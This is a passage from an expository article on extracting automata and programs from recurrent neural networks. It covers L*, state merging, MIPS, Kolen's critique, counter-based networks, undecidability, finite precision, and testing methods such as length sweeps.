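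This growth is informative because L\* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits what it has learned, and the 2018 method returns only counterexamples that it has confirmed on the network. An extracted automaton therefore never has more states than it needs to describe the network's behaviour. If the automaton for a simple task is large, the network has learned something more complicated than the task. Clustering does not guarantee this, because a bad partition can add states that minimization does not remove.

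### Errors that test sets had missed

The 2018 method worked well on networks that had learned their task. Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU with 100 units per layer on each Tomita grammar, and the method extracted the correct automaton from each one in under two seconds. They also tested it on 54 networks trained on randomly generated automata of five or ten states, limiting each extraction to 30 seconds. In 36 cases the method settled on an automaton for exactly the language the network had been trained on.

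Its most useful results came from networks that only seemed to have learned their task. The three networks below were correct on every string in their training sets, which contained 20,000 or 40,000 strings, and on all 2,000 strings in their test sets:

| Task | Network | A string it wrongly accepted | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | LSTM | 25.net, which has no @ | 1.6 seconds |
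| Lists of items in square brackets | GRU | An opening bracket, one item and two commas | 8.6 seconds |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters among them | LSTM | aca11, which never gets past 1 | 85.4 seconds |

On the digit task, L\* had already proposed the correct automaton for the task before the search found aca11. An analyst who stopped at that automaton would have missed that the network behaves differently from it.

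The test sets came from the same source as the training sets, so they missed these errors. Invalid email addresses, for example, were mostly small alterations of valid ones. Random sampling also missed the email network's errors, finding no counterexample in 400 seconds apart from the one supplied at the start.

Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognize balanced parentheses with letters scattered among them. Each automaton that L\* proposed was correct up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample added another level. With the 2018 check, extraction reached depth 8 for both networks within 400 seconds. With random sampling, it reached only depth 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM, because random strings are rarely balanced and deeply nested. One of the last counterexamples from the GRU was an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

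Extraction is less satisfying when a network has learned a complicated wrong rule. After 400 seconds, it had produced an automaton of 441 states for the list network and one of 118 states for the digit network. Both automata agreed with their networks on every training string and on at least 99.9% of random samples, but few people could understand a 441-state table by reading it.

For the email network, the last automaton had 134 states and was hardly better than chance on the training set. Extraction had shown that the network was wrong but had not recovered the rule it followed. The alphabet has 38 characters, so L\* has to query the network on all 38 continuations of each state, or about 5,000 strings for 134 states. It repeats these queries with every ending that it uses to tell states apart.

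### Other ways to look for counterexamples

Later work has kept L\* but changed how the program answers equivalence queries. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud divide the hidden states with flat boundaries (hyperplanes) instead of curved ones. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, ignore the hidden states and use the proposed automaton to choose which strings to test. This treats the network as a black box, so the same program works for any architecture.

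The learning algorithm can change too. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compared L\* with an algorithm called KV. Both end with the same automaton if the tests find every counterexample. L\* explores more broadly and needs fewer rounds, so it depends less on the tests. KV takes n rounds to build an automaton with n states, so an analyst can stop it early if the automaton keeps growing because no finite one fits.

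All of these methods need a list of input symbols. This is a problem for networks that read sensor data, where every input is a vector of real numbers. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract a kind of automaton that can handle an infinite alphabet. Their method is passive, meaning it learns from a fixed dataset instead of choosing its own queries. They first compared it with an existing extraction method on the Tomita grammars, but these have only two symbols, so the comparison doesn't test how well the method handles an infinite alphabet.

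*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* presents a method for building an accurate transducer, an automaton that turns one string into another, rather than for explaining an existing network. The method therefore changes the network's architecture and training to make clustering easier. Success with such a network does not show that clustering would work on one trained in the ordinary way.

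### Merging the states of a tree

State merging needs no equivalence queries and no choice of K. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start from the kind of tree that appeared in the parity experiment, with a separate state for every beginning of every sampled string. For each state they record the network's answer and its hidden state. The program then merges two states if they meet both of these conditions:

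- The network gives the same answer in both.
- The cosine similarity of their hidden states is above 1 − κ.

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Merging states creates loops in the tree, which let the automaton handle strings that were not in the sample. Minimization then removes any remaining duplicate states.

The analyst has to choose κ. Merrill and Tsilivis used 0.01 for networks of 100 tanh units, which gives a similarity threshold of 0.99. This value is reasonable because most units in a well-trained tanh network end up close to −1 or 1. If every unit were exactly at one of these values, two states that differed in a single unit would have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The threshold keeps such states separate but still merges states that differ only by a little noise.

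For grammar 2, κ = 0.5 merged too much and left an automaton that accepted only the empty string. A very low κ left many redundant states, but minimization removed them. Setting κ too low is therefore safer than setting it too high, just as using too many clusters is safer than using too few.

The table compares the methods on the Tomita grammars:

| Study | Network | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
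| Wang and colleagues, 2017 | Second-order | k-means, K from 3 to 15 | 50% to 100% of automata correct, depending on the grammar |
| Wang and colleagues, 2018 | Simple, LSTM and GRU | k-means, K from 3 to 15 | Some correct on grammars 1–4 and 7, none on 5 and 6 |
| Weiss and colleagues, 2018 | GRU | L\* with the equivalence check | Correct on all seven |
| Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022 | Simple | k-means, K = 20 | Correct on 1–6, 57% accuracy on 7 |
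| Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022 | Simple | State merging | Correct on 1–6, and in three of five attempts on 7 |

Each extraction by state merging used 300 strings of 10 symbols, and Merrill and Tsilivis tested the resulting automata on strings of up to 50 symbols. The five automata for grammar 7 averaged 99.6% accuracy, so the two imperfect ones averaged about 99%.

The two k-means results for simple networks conflict on grammars 5 and 6. In the 2018 study, clustering never found the correct automaton for either grammar, but in the 2022 study it found both. The later study used more clusters, trained its networks on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols instead of short strings, and kept training them long after they had stopped making mistakes. Readers therefore can't rank the extraction methods from the table alone, because some of the variation comes from the networks.

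### Training past convergence

Merrill and Tsilivis separately examined the effect of longer training. Their networks reached 100% accuracy on strings of 200 symbols within one or two passes through the training data, and were then trained for about 20 more. For grammar 6, Merrill and Tsilivis extracted automata from the same network after 2 passes and after 20. The network was 100% accurate both times, but extracting a correct automaton took far fewer sample strings after 20 passes.

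On grammars 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging also tended to fall as training continued, although it sometimes jumped temporarily. This fits van Rossem and Saxe's finding that training itself merges hidden states. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that the weights keep growing and push the tanh units closer to −1 and 1, where the network behaves more like an automaton. They call this explanation speculative.

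An analyst should extract from several saved versions of a network, including late ones. But an automaton from a late version may not describe an earlier one, even if both have perfect test scores.

### Turning a network into Python

An automaton is an awkward way to describe anything involving numbers. If a network reports the sum of the last five digits it has read, an automaton describing it needs 100,000 states, one for each combination of five digits. A program can do the same job by storing the digits in five variables and adding them.

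Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of description in *Opening the AI black box*. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), trains a network on examples of a task and converts the network into Python without human help.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that gets every test example right, trying five seeds at each size. Sixteen of the 62 tasks needed only one hidden number, and the most demanding needed 81. On the task of reporting the number from k steps ago, the smallest network had k + 1 hidden numbers, one for each value it had to store.

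The second step simplifies the weights without changing what the network does, using the freedom that weight symmetries allow. Five procedures run in a fixed order:

1. Whitening rescales the hidden state so that it varies equally in all directions, which makes the next calculation more reliable.
2. A change of coordinates to Jordan normal form makes the hidden numbers affect one another as little as possible.
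3. A Toeplitz transformation uses the remaining freedom to simplify the input weights.
4. De-biasing removes unnecessary constants.
5. Quantization rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

These steps can greatly change the final program. With them, the program for adding the last five numbers stored those numbers and added them up, whereas without them it mixed its variables together with constants such as 190 and 480.

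In the third step, MIPS looks for bits or integers in the hidden states. If the states form 2ᵇ clusters, MIPS treats them as b bits. It tries every way of assigning bit patterns to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits and 40,320 for three, but about 2 × 10¹³ for four, so this search works only for a few bits.

Integers appear as evenly spaced points. For example, if a hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, and the values equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS replaces the values with 1, 2, 4 and 5. With several hidden numbers, it looks for a regular grid in the same way.

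The network is now a lookup table from old bits or integers to new ones, and the last step is to find a short formula that reproduces the table. For binary addition, MIPS found two bits, which it called a and b. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, starting from the right, its formulas are:

next_a = b ^ c ^ d

next_b = b+c+d>1

The symbol ^ is exclusive-or, a is the output digit and b is the carry. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 1 in binary, the program starts with b = 0 and reads the rightmost digits, 1 and 1. It outputs 0 and carries 1. Next it reads 1 and 0, outputs 0 and carries 1. Then it reads 0 and 0 and outputs 1. The result is 100, or 4. MIPS recovered this method, which children learn at school, from the network's hidden states alone.

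### What MIPS could not convert

MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of the 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues included only tasks on which training had reached 100% accuracy on the test examples, so the success rate doesn't cover networks that had learned their task imperfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that tried to write the programs from examples, solved 30 tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison dates from January 2024, so we can infer little from it about current language models.

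The results for some groups of similar tasks form a clear pattern:

| Task | Solved |
|---|---|
| Report the current number or an earlier one, or add up previous numbers | 13 of 13 |
| Add two numbers in base 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Add two numbers in bases 3 to 7 | 0 of 5 |
| Keep a running total modulo 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Keep a running total modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 | 0 of 5 |
| Report the smallest, largest or most common number so far | 0 of 5 |

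MIPS also solved parity. It did best when the hidden state held a couple of bits or when the answer was a simple sum.

Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. In both, the hidden states did not convert cleanly into exact bits or integers. In some networks the states almost formed a grid, but noise and non-linearity distorted it, so a few entries in the lookup table were wrong. A person could still guess the formula from such a table, but the program needed a formula that fitted every entry. In other networks, such as those that reported the most common number, the hidden state stored information as continuous quantities and did not form a grid.

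All 30 of these networks gave the right answers on the test examples, so a network can perform a simple task perfectly in tests and still do it in a way that this method cannot express.

### Proving that the description fits the network

Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to show that the extracted addition program works for numbers of any length. The proof applies only to the program, because MIPS replaces the network's approximate values with exact ones and can thereby produce a correct program from a faulty network. For example, if the weight w in the simpler parity network were 0.9999, rounding would change it to 1, and the resulting program would be correct on every string, unlike the original network.

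One way to close this gap is to draw a region around each cluster of hidden states and prove that, for every input symbol, the update rule sends all of each region into a single region. If the output is also the same throughout each region, the network must agree with the automaton on strings of any length. The sturdier parity network passes this test at w = 0.9 with regions from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 1. For either input symbol, every hidden state in a region leads to exactly 0 or exactly 1, as the parity table requires. The simpler network at w = 0.9 fails because its stored value drifts out of any such region.

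Another way to check an extracted automaton is to establish a bound on how complicated the network's behaviour can be. If two automata with n and m states disagree on any string, they disagree on one with at most n + m − 2 symbols. If an analyst knew that a network behaved like an automaton with no more than 20 states, they could check a proposed two-state automaton by comparing it with the network on every string of up to 20 symbols, about two million strings for a two-symbol alphabet. For a trained network, the only bound that is certain in advance usually comes from the number of values its hidden state can take, which is far too large for this kind of test.

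## Where extraction reaches its limits

Extraction can fail because the program is too crude, because the network does something that no finite automaton can do, or because no general method can answer the question. These failures look alike, since in each case the extracted automaton keeps growing or disagrees with the network on new strings. An analyst needs to identify the cause because each has a different remedy.

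### Cells that the observer chooses

Methods that group hidden states by distance assume that nearby states can be treated as the same. In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that the resulting automaton may reflect the observer's choices more than the network. In automata theory, two states are the same if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. In a chaotic network, two hidden states can be very close together and still lead to different outputs for some future input.

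One of Kolen's examples has a single number as its state and no input. Its rule is h' = 4h(1 − h), and its output is A below 0.5 and B above. Two nearby starting points give these states:

| Start | Step 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.840 | 0.538 | 0.994 | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.321 | 0.872 | 0.448 |
| 0.301 | 0.842 | 0.533 | 0.996 | 0.018 | 0.069 | 0.258 | 0.765 | 0.719 |

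The outputs match for seven steps and differ at the eighth. If a program puts both starting points in one cell, that cell seems to lead to two different output sequences, as if the system were random. Under this rule, small distances double at each step on average, so making the cells a thousand times narrower only postpones the problem by about ten steps. Kolen found the same behaviour in a network of three tanh units, where a thousand states within 0.01 of one point first gave different outputs at the seventh step.

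Kolen's other argument uses a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes r if it is to the right of a line and l if it is to the left. Each run of r's is followed by a run of l's of nearly the same length. Across wheels of many speeds, the runs can have any length, so describing all the records requires a context-free grammar, which can make one count depend on another. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, three counts have to match, which requires a more powerful context-sensitive grammar. The wheels are the same in both cases, so Kolen concluded that the complexity comes from the method of observation.

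The wheel is only a limited objection to extraction. The grammars describe a whole collection of wheels, but a single wheel with two regions produces at most three different pairs of runs, which a finite automaton could list. A network trained to recognize a language also has an output, which determines what counts as a different answer before the cells are chosen. If the cells are chosen badly, further runs can then show that the extracted automaton is wrong, as the string 10000000 does for the parity network at w = 0.9.

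### Replies to Kolen

Wang and colleagues replied with experiments on ten networks they had trained for each Tomita grammar, each starting from a different random hidden state. With enough clusters, the extracted automata were accurate and varied little between networks. They concluded that extraction is very insensitive to initial conditions. But they trained a new network for each starting state, while Kolen's argument concerns nearby states in the same network. Their results suggest that networks trained on these grammars are rarely chaotic in a way that matters for extraction, but don't show that extraction would work on a chaotic network.

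Casey's *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* provided the theoretical reply in 1996, with the theorem mentioned in the previous section. The theorem means that if a network robustly carries out a finite automaton's computation, the cells are a property of the network, and the analyst only has to find them.

Noise strengthens this reply. Maass and Orponen proved that even arbitrarily small noise reduces such systems to the power of finite automata, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*. Casey's *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* concerns a similar result for recurrent networks.

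Maass and Sontag showed in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that networks with Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, cannot recognize even many languages that finite automata can. For example, if a network tracks parity and noise has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping its stored bit at each step, the network is right only 57% of the time after a million symbols.

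These theorems apply to networks that have to work despite noise. A digital computer normally rounds the same way every time, so a network running on one can rely on tiny differences that noise would destroy.

A practical answer is to group states by how the network behaves after reaching them, instead of by their position in state space. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici describe an extraction program that does this in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*. The program doesn't use the network's weights or layout, and they applied it to a network trained to predict language. The equivalence check used with L\* has a similar safeguard, since it splits a cell only after a real string shows that the cell is too coarse.

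Kolen accepted that the network's true dynamics may not matter to an engineer who wants only the automaton and discards the network, but they do matter to anyone who plans to use the network.

### Networks that count

Some networks learn a language that no finite automaton can recognize. The standard example is aⁿbⁿ, which contains every string of n a's followed by n b's. Suppose an automaton with 100 states recognized it. Among the 101 strings of 0 to 100 a's, two must lead to the same state. If those are the strings of 3 and 7 a's, then the automaton must accept both or reject both when three b's are added to each, although only the first is in the language.

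A finite automaton can recognise aⁿbⁿ up to a fixed limit on n, but the number of states it needs grows with that limit. The smallest one that accepts aⁿbⁿ for n from 1 to 100, and nothing else, has 202 states. A counter machine, which is a finite automaton with counters attached, needs three states and a single counter, however large n is. It adds 1 for each a, subtracts 1 for each b, and accepts if the counter ends at 0 and no a came after a b.

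An LSTM can do the same. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explain that one entry of its cell can serve as the counter. If the forget and input gates are both 1 and the proposed value is +1 for each a and −1 for each b, the entry goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 on aaabbb. Other entries can record whether a b has appeared. The output tanh(c) is 0 only when the counter is 0, so the rest of the network can easily detect when the numbers of a's and b's match.

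A GRU has no such counter because its state stays between −1 and 1. It could halve a stored value at every a, but it cannot double it again, so it would need a second value to count the b's. Comparing the two values soon becomes impractical because the 101st halving changes a value by only about 4 × 10⁻³¹. A simple ReLU network can count with two units per counter, one for additions and one for subtractions, but exploding gradients make such networks hard to train.

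### How the learned counter drifts

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten hidden units on aⁿbⁿ and on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, then tested them at larger n:

| Language | Largest n in training | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100 | Correct up to n = 256, then rejects aⁿbⁿ and accepts strings with one b too many | Accepts one b too many above n = 38, and rejects aⁿbⁿ above n = 198 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 50 | Correct up to n = 100, then also accepts one b too many, and rejects aⁿbⁿcⁿ above n = 120 | Accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's, and rejects aⁿbⁿcⁿ above n = 63 |

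The GRU made mistakes within its training range even though it was trained until it made none on held-out examples. Near misses were probably too rare to reveal the fault. The counts in each negative example were drawn independently, so if the draws were uniform, only about 1% of the negative examples for aⁿbⁿ had exactly one b too many.

The LSTM fails at large n because its gates don't open and close completely. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that rises by 0.99 per a and falls by only 0.98 per b. After n of each, it stands at 0.01n instead of 0. If the network accepts whenever the counter is within 0.5 of zero, it starts rejecting aⁿbⁿ just above n = 50, and by then it wrongly accepts aⁿbⁿ⁺¹. A failure just above n = 256 would correspond to a mismatch of about 0.002 per pair of symbols.

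On a test set of random strings with n up to about 200, the LSTM scored 100% on aⁿbⁿ, compared with 87% for the GRU. The test strings were too short to reach the length at which the LSTM's counter fails. The paper describes only one network of each kind for each language, so the lengths in the table may vary between seeds.

A finite automaton is a poor description of this LSTM, because it needs hundreds of states to copy the LSTM's behaviour up to n = 256. Two step sizes and an acceptance threshold describe the same behaviour and also predict roughly where the LSTM goes wrong. The obstacle is the kind of description the extraction program searches for. A program that searched for counters could still succeed if it kept the measured step sizes instead of rounding them to 1.

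Counters do not cover every case either. A machine with counters that reads one symbol per step cannot recognize strings that mirror themselves around a marked centre, such as abxba, because it would have to remember the order of the letters. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, also reports networks that learned languages finite automata cannot recognize, relying on how the state moves over time rather than on fixed regions.

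### Automata too large to read

Even when a finite automaton can match the network, it may be too large to read. Weiss and colleagues report that for some networks, running their extraction until the automaton and the cells agree can take a long time and produce more than 30,000 states. They set limits on time or size, and when a limit was reached they returned the last automaton that L\* had proposed. These unfinished automata still matched their networks well on new strings. Long counterexamples often made the automaton much bigger without making it more accurate, so their program always returned the shortest counterexample available.

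An automaton with 30,000 states and two input symbols has a table of 60,000 entries. A person reading one entry per second would need almost 17 hours and would probably still not understand the rule, but a computer can check the automaton for a specific property quickly. Suppose the automaton describes a network that checks email addresses, and the analyst wants to know whether it accepts any string without an @. A program can follow the automaton alongside a two-state machine that records whether an @ has appeared, exploring at most 60,000 combinations of states in well under a second. A large automaton can therefore still be useful if the analyst knows which property to check and the automaton matches the network.

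An extracted automaton can have many states even when the network follows a simple rule. If a network tracks 20 independent yes-or-no facts, a single automaton needs 2²⁰ states, or about a million, to describe it, while twenty two-state automata need only 40 in total. A program that extracts one large automaton does not reveal this structure unless a later step splits the automaton into smaller ones.

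### A Turing machine in the hidden state

A Turing machine is an idealized computer with an unlimited tape that can carry out any algorithm. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine. Their networks have rational weights and use an activation function that leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, sets lower values to 0, and sets higher values to 1. A network of 1,058 units can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

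The construction stores the tape as two stacks, one for each side of the machine's current position. A single hidden value q holds a whole stack, as digits in base 4:

- To add a 0 to the stack, replace q with q/4 + 1/4. To add a 1, replace it with q/4 + 3/4.
- To read the top symbol, compute 4q − 2 and cut the result off at 0 and 1.
- To remove the top symbol, replace q with 4q − 1 if it is a 0, or with 4q − 3 if it is a 1.

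Adding a 1 to an empty stack (q = 0) gives q = 0.75, and then adding a 0 gives q = 0.4375. Reading the top gives 4 × 0.4375 − 2 = −0.25, which the cut-off turns into 0, the symbol just added. Removing that symbol returns q to 0.75.

Because such networks can run any program, no algorithm can decide for all of them whether a given unit ever takes the value 0, or whether the network ever reaches a fixed point from a given starting state, as Siegelmann and Sontag show. Searches for fixed points can still succeed on particular networks, as they did in the sentiment study. If units output only 0 or 1, an algorithm can decide whether a given unit ever takes the value 0, because these networks have finitely many states.

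The theorem depends on assumptions that practical networks do not meet. Each stored symbol needs more digits, and Weiss and colleagues estimate that 32-bit numbers leave room for only about 15 zeros on a stack. The simulated machine may also need any number of steps, whereas a practical network usually takes one per input item. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that the "linear time" in the original result is linear in the Turing machine's running time, which has no limit. Weiss and colleagues also think backpropagation is unlikely to find such carefully arranged weights.

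### Comparing a network with an automaton

The undecidability of equivalence, mentioned at the start, follows from the same construction. In the proof by Marzouk and de la Higuera, every string consists only of a's. The automaton has one state and always assigns probability ½ to the string ending there. The network simulates a Turing machine, one step per symbol, and makes the same prediction as the automaton until the machine halts, when the network changes its prediction. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every machine.

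This proof doesn't need extra computing time between symbols, since a longer string gives the machine more steps. It does need unlimited precision and strings of unlimited length. Marzouk and de la Higuera also prove results under other assumptions:

| Question | Network | Strings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the network assign the same probabilities as the automaton? | ReLU, unlimited precision | Any length | No general algorithm |
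| Same question | ReLU, unlimited precision | Up to length m | Takes exponential time in the worst case |
| Do any two probabilities differ by more than c? | Any computable activation function, probabilities adding up to 1 | Any length | An algorithm exists |
| Same question | Same, also LSTMs and GRUs, even with 2-bit numbers | Up to a given length | NP-hard, so probably no fast general algorithm |

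"Exponential" in the second row means exponential in the number of digits in m. The proof again uses strings of a's, so there is only one string of each length, and an analyst could run the network on all of them. The result means that no general shortcut is dramatically faster than this.

The algorithm in the third row lists strings one by one and adds up their probabilities. With c = 0.01, it can stop once the listed strings account for at least 99% of the probability under both the network and the automaton. Any remaining string then has a probability of at most 0.01 under each, so the two probabilities can't differ by more than 0.01. But with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, so the list could be too long to compute. The method also assumes that the network's probabilities add up to 1. Marzouk and de la Higuera cite a proof by Chen and colleagues that no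 general algorithm can check this for ReLU networks.

The last row is weaker evidence about recurrent networks than it appears. The proof uses a network with no useful memory, and the difficulty comes entirely from the automaton, which can follow many paths on the same string. Most extraction methods produce deterministic automata, which follow only one path per string, so the proof does not show that comparing them with a network is hard.

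### What finite precision changes

The undecidability results do not apply to real networks, which have finite precision. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that recurrent networks gain the power of a Turing machine when they have unlimited precision and unlimited computing time between symbols, and real networks have neither. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves the result mentioned in the first section, that finite-precision simple networks are equivalent to finite automata. Its construction needs one ReLU unit for each pair of state and input symbol, so parity needs four.

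"Finite precision" here means a fixed number of bits, which is a stricter limit than in the result that LSTMs can count without limit at finite precision, so the two results are compatible. With a fixed number of bits, every counter eventually stops. A standard 16-bit floating-point number can count up in steps of 1 only to 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back to 2,048. An LSTM with perfect gates and 16-bit numbers would therefore accept 2,049 a's followed by 2,048 b's. With 32-bit numbers, the same error appears just above 16.7 million.

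If a network stores its state in a fixed number of bits, a program can in principle decide whether the network is equivalent to a given automaton. The program follows both machines through every reachable combination of states and stops when no new ones appear. But a network with 128 units of 16 bits each has up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ states, or about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ states per second would need about 10⁵⁹⁸ seconds to check them all, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

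Finite precision thus turns a problem with no general solution into one that is far too large to solve by enumeration. Some networks may still be easy to analyse, because a trained network may reach only a tiny fraction of its possible states, and a proof about regions can cover enormous numbers of states at once, as it did for the sturdier parity network.

### Training networks to have discrete states

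A designer can build cells into the network instead of looking for them after training. In 1993, Zeng and colleagues replaced the continuous state with the output of a step function but kept the continuous version for computing gradients. Das and Mozer combined an ordinary recurrent network with a clustering method that learns during training. They assumed that the task needs a finite set of states and that errors in the weights add noise to them. After each step, their network replaces its noisy state with the discrete state that most probably produced it.

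At w = 0.9, the simpler parity network is correct on strings of any length if its state is rounded to 0 or 1 after every step. A stored 1 falls to 0.9 after an input of 0, and rounding returns it to 1. However, the rounding step has a slope of 0 almost everywhere, so no useful gradient passes through it. Secure storage again conflicts with trainability, which is why Zeng and colleagues kept a continuous version for training.

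Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that requiring a network to be interpretable by design inevitably reduces what it can express. Whether this lowers accuracy depends on the task. A network that computes parity loses no accuracy, but a sentiment classifier that adds up small pieces of evidence could lose a lot. If its total had to be a multiple of 0.1, rounding would erase the effect of a word worth 0.04 each time, so 20 such words in a row would contribute 0 instead of 0.8. Finer steps reduce this loss but require more states. Neither example measures the loss in a trained network, so a designer can't use them to predict how much accuracy a network would lose on a new task.

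A network with discrete states can also be hard to interpret. Kolen objected that the states in Zeng and colleagues' network cluster only because the step function forces them to the corners of the state space, as in a digital circuit. A network with 128 such units has 2¹²⁸ corners, or about 3 × 10³⁸. An analyst can interpret such a network only if training also keeps the number of states it uses small or arranges them in parts that can be understood separately.

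### Built in, or not yet solved

One reading of this evidence is that the expressive power of recurrent networks makes extraction difficult. Marzouk and de la Higuera measure interpretability by how hard it is to compute a finite-state description, and by that measure they call the trade-off between interpretability and expressive power unavoidable. Kolen went further, arguing that finite-state concepts make no sense for systems with continuous states and that researchers should study them as dynamical systems instead.

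The other explanation is that the tools are immature and that nobody trained these networks to be easy to interpret. Clustering had failed on simple networks for two of the seven Tomita grammars, but Merrill and Tsilivis later extracted faithful automata for all seven, and longer training made extraction easier. An ordinary loss depends only on the outputs, so it does not penalize a network for storing a simple rule in a tangled way. MIPS also failed on many tasks even though a short program can produce the right answers.

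For small formal tasks, the second reading is better supported. The undecidability theorems show that no method can work on every unlimited-precision network, but they do not identify any trained network that resists analysis. They also leave open whether a different kind of description, such as one with counters or several small automata, would be short.

Networks trained on natural language are much harder to judge. Results on seven grammars whose automata have at most five states provide little evidence about them, and nobody knows how short an accurate description of such a network could be. Researchers could investigate this by training networks on tasks with known rules of increasing length. If extraction failed mainly as the rules grew longer, the difficulty would lie largely in the tasks. If it failed as the networks grew wider while the rule stayed the same, the tools or the training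 would be the more likely cause.

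## Testing for failures before use

When nobody has a short, exact description of a network, anyone who wants to rely on it has to test it. Each kind of test covers some inputs and misses others. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because a network that fails one of them doesn't need the more laborious ones.

### Random sampling

The simplest test is to run the network on random inputs and check its answers. If the network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. The 95% limit rises from about 3/n with no failures to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

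Random testing can miss rare failures. The parity network at w = 0.9 fails on two of the 256 strings of length 8, and a test of 100 random strings of that length misses both 46% of the time. A tester would need 382 random strings for a 95% chance of finding an error. Testing all 256 strings takes less work and is certain to find both.

The limit also applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests. At w = 0.99 and length 70, the parity network fails on two of the 2⁷⁰ possible strings, those that have a 1 followed by 68 zeros and then either symbol. A test on a million random strings would almost certainly miss both. But if the real inputs came from a sensor that reports a single 1 and then stays at 0 for minutes, the network would fail every time.

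Two common mistakes make the limit invalid. One is to fix the network after a failure and then retest it on the same inputs, since the developer has now fitted the network to them. The other is to count related inputs as independent. If 1,000 recordings come from 20 machines and the network's success depends mainly on the machine, the tester has closer to 20 tests than 1,000, and the limit is about 14% of machines.

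### The length sweep

A length sweep repeats the sampling test at increasing lengths. For the parity network at w = 0.99, random strings of 100 symbols practically never reveal the fault, but the error rate is about 3% at 200 symbols, 24% at 300 and 46% at 500. Doubling the length each time covers a wide range with few tests.

The sweep should also record the hidden states, because they can drift before any answer goes wrong, as they do in the parity network. Useful measurements at each position include the mean and spread of the states and the share of values outside the range observed during training.

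A language model's task usually has no single right answer, so testers measure perplexity by position. They run the model on many texts and compute perplexity separately for the 1st token, the 2nd, and so on. A single figure for the whole text can hide a failure. If perplexity is 10 for the first 90% of a text and 40 for the rest, the overall figure is only 11.5.

A sweep over input lengths provides no evidence about lengths beyond the longest one tested. The LSTM with the drifting counter, for example, worked up to n = 256 and then failed. Random sampling at each length can also miss failures on extreme inputs, so the sweep should include extreme inputs as well as random ones.

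### States that training never visited

Recurrent language models often do badly on texts longer than those they were trained on, although their update rule can run for any number of steps. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, used perplexity by position to study why. They tested Mamba, Mamba-2 and two similar linear recurrences, Gated Linear Attention and RWKV-v6. They counted a model as generalizing only if its perplexity at later positions never rose above the lowest value it had reached within the training length.

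Models trained on short sequences failed this test, and larger models needed longer training sequences to pass it. The failure appeared only after a lot of training. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, handled longer texts well until its training reached roughly 13 billion tokens. That is about 7.5 times the amount recommended for its size by the Chinchilla scaling laws, a standard guide to dividing computation between model size and data. An early version of a model can therefore pass a length sweep that the finished model fails.

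The hidden states also kept changing beyond the training length. In the official Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the spread of the hidden values almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu then measured how strongly early tokens still affect a prediction. Their measure, Effective Remembrance, compares the model's next-token probabilities after the whole text with its probabilities after the same text without its first t tokens. It adds up the absolute differences and halves the total, so 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum. For example, suppose three possible next tokens have these probabilities:

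| Next token | After the whole text | Without the early tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Half of the total is 0.2. In ordinary text, the first few tokens should hardly affect a prediction thousands of tokens later. But in the Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, removing them greatly changed the prediction at position 8,192. The measure doesn't show whether the early tokens make a prediction worse, since a model that has to recall a name from the first line should also score high. The evidence that predictions get worse is the rise in perplexity.

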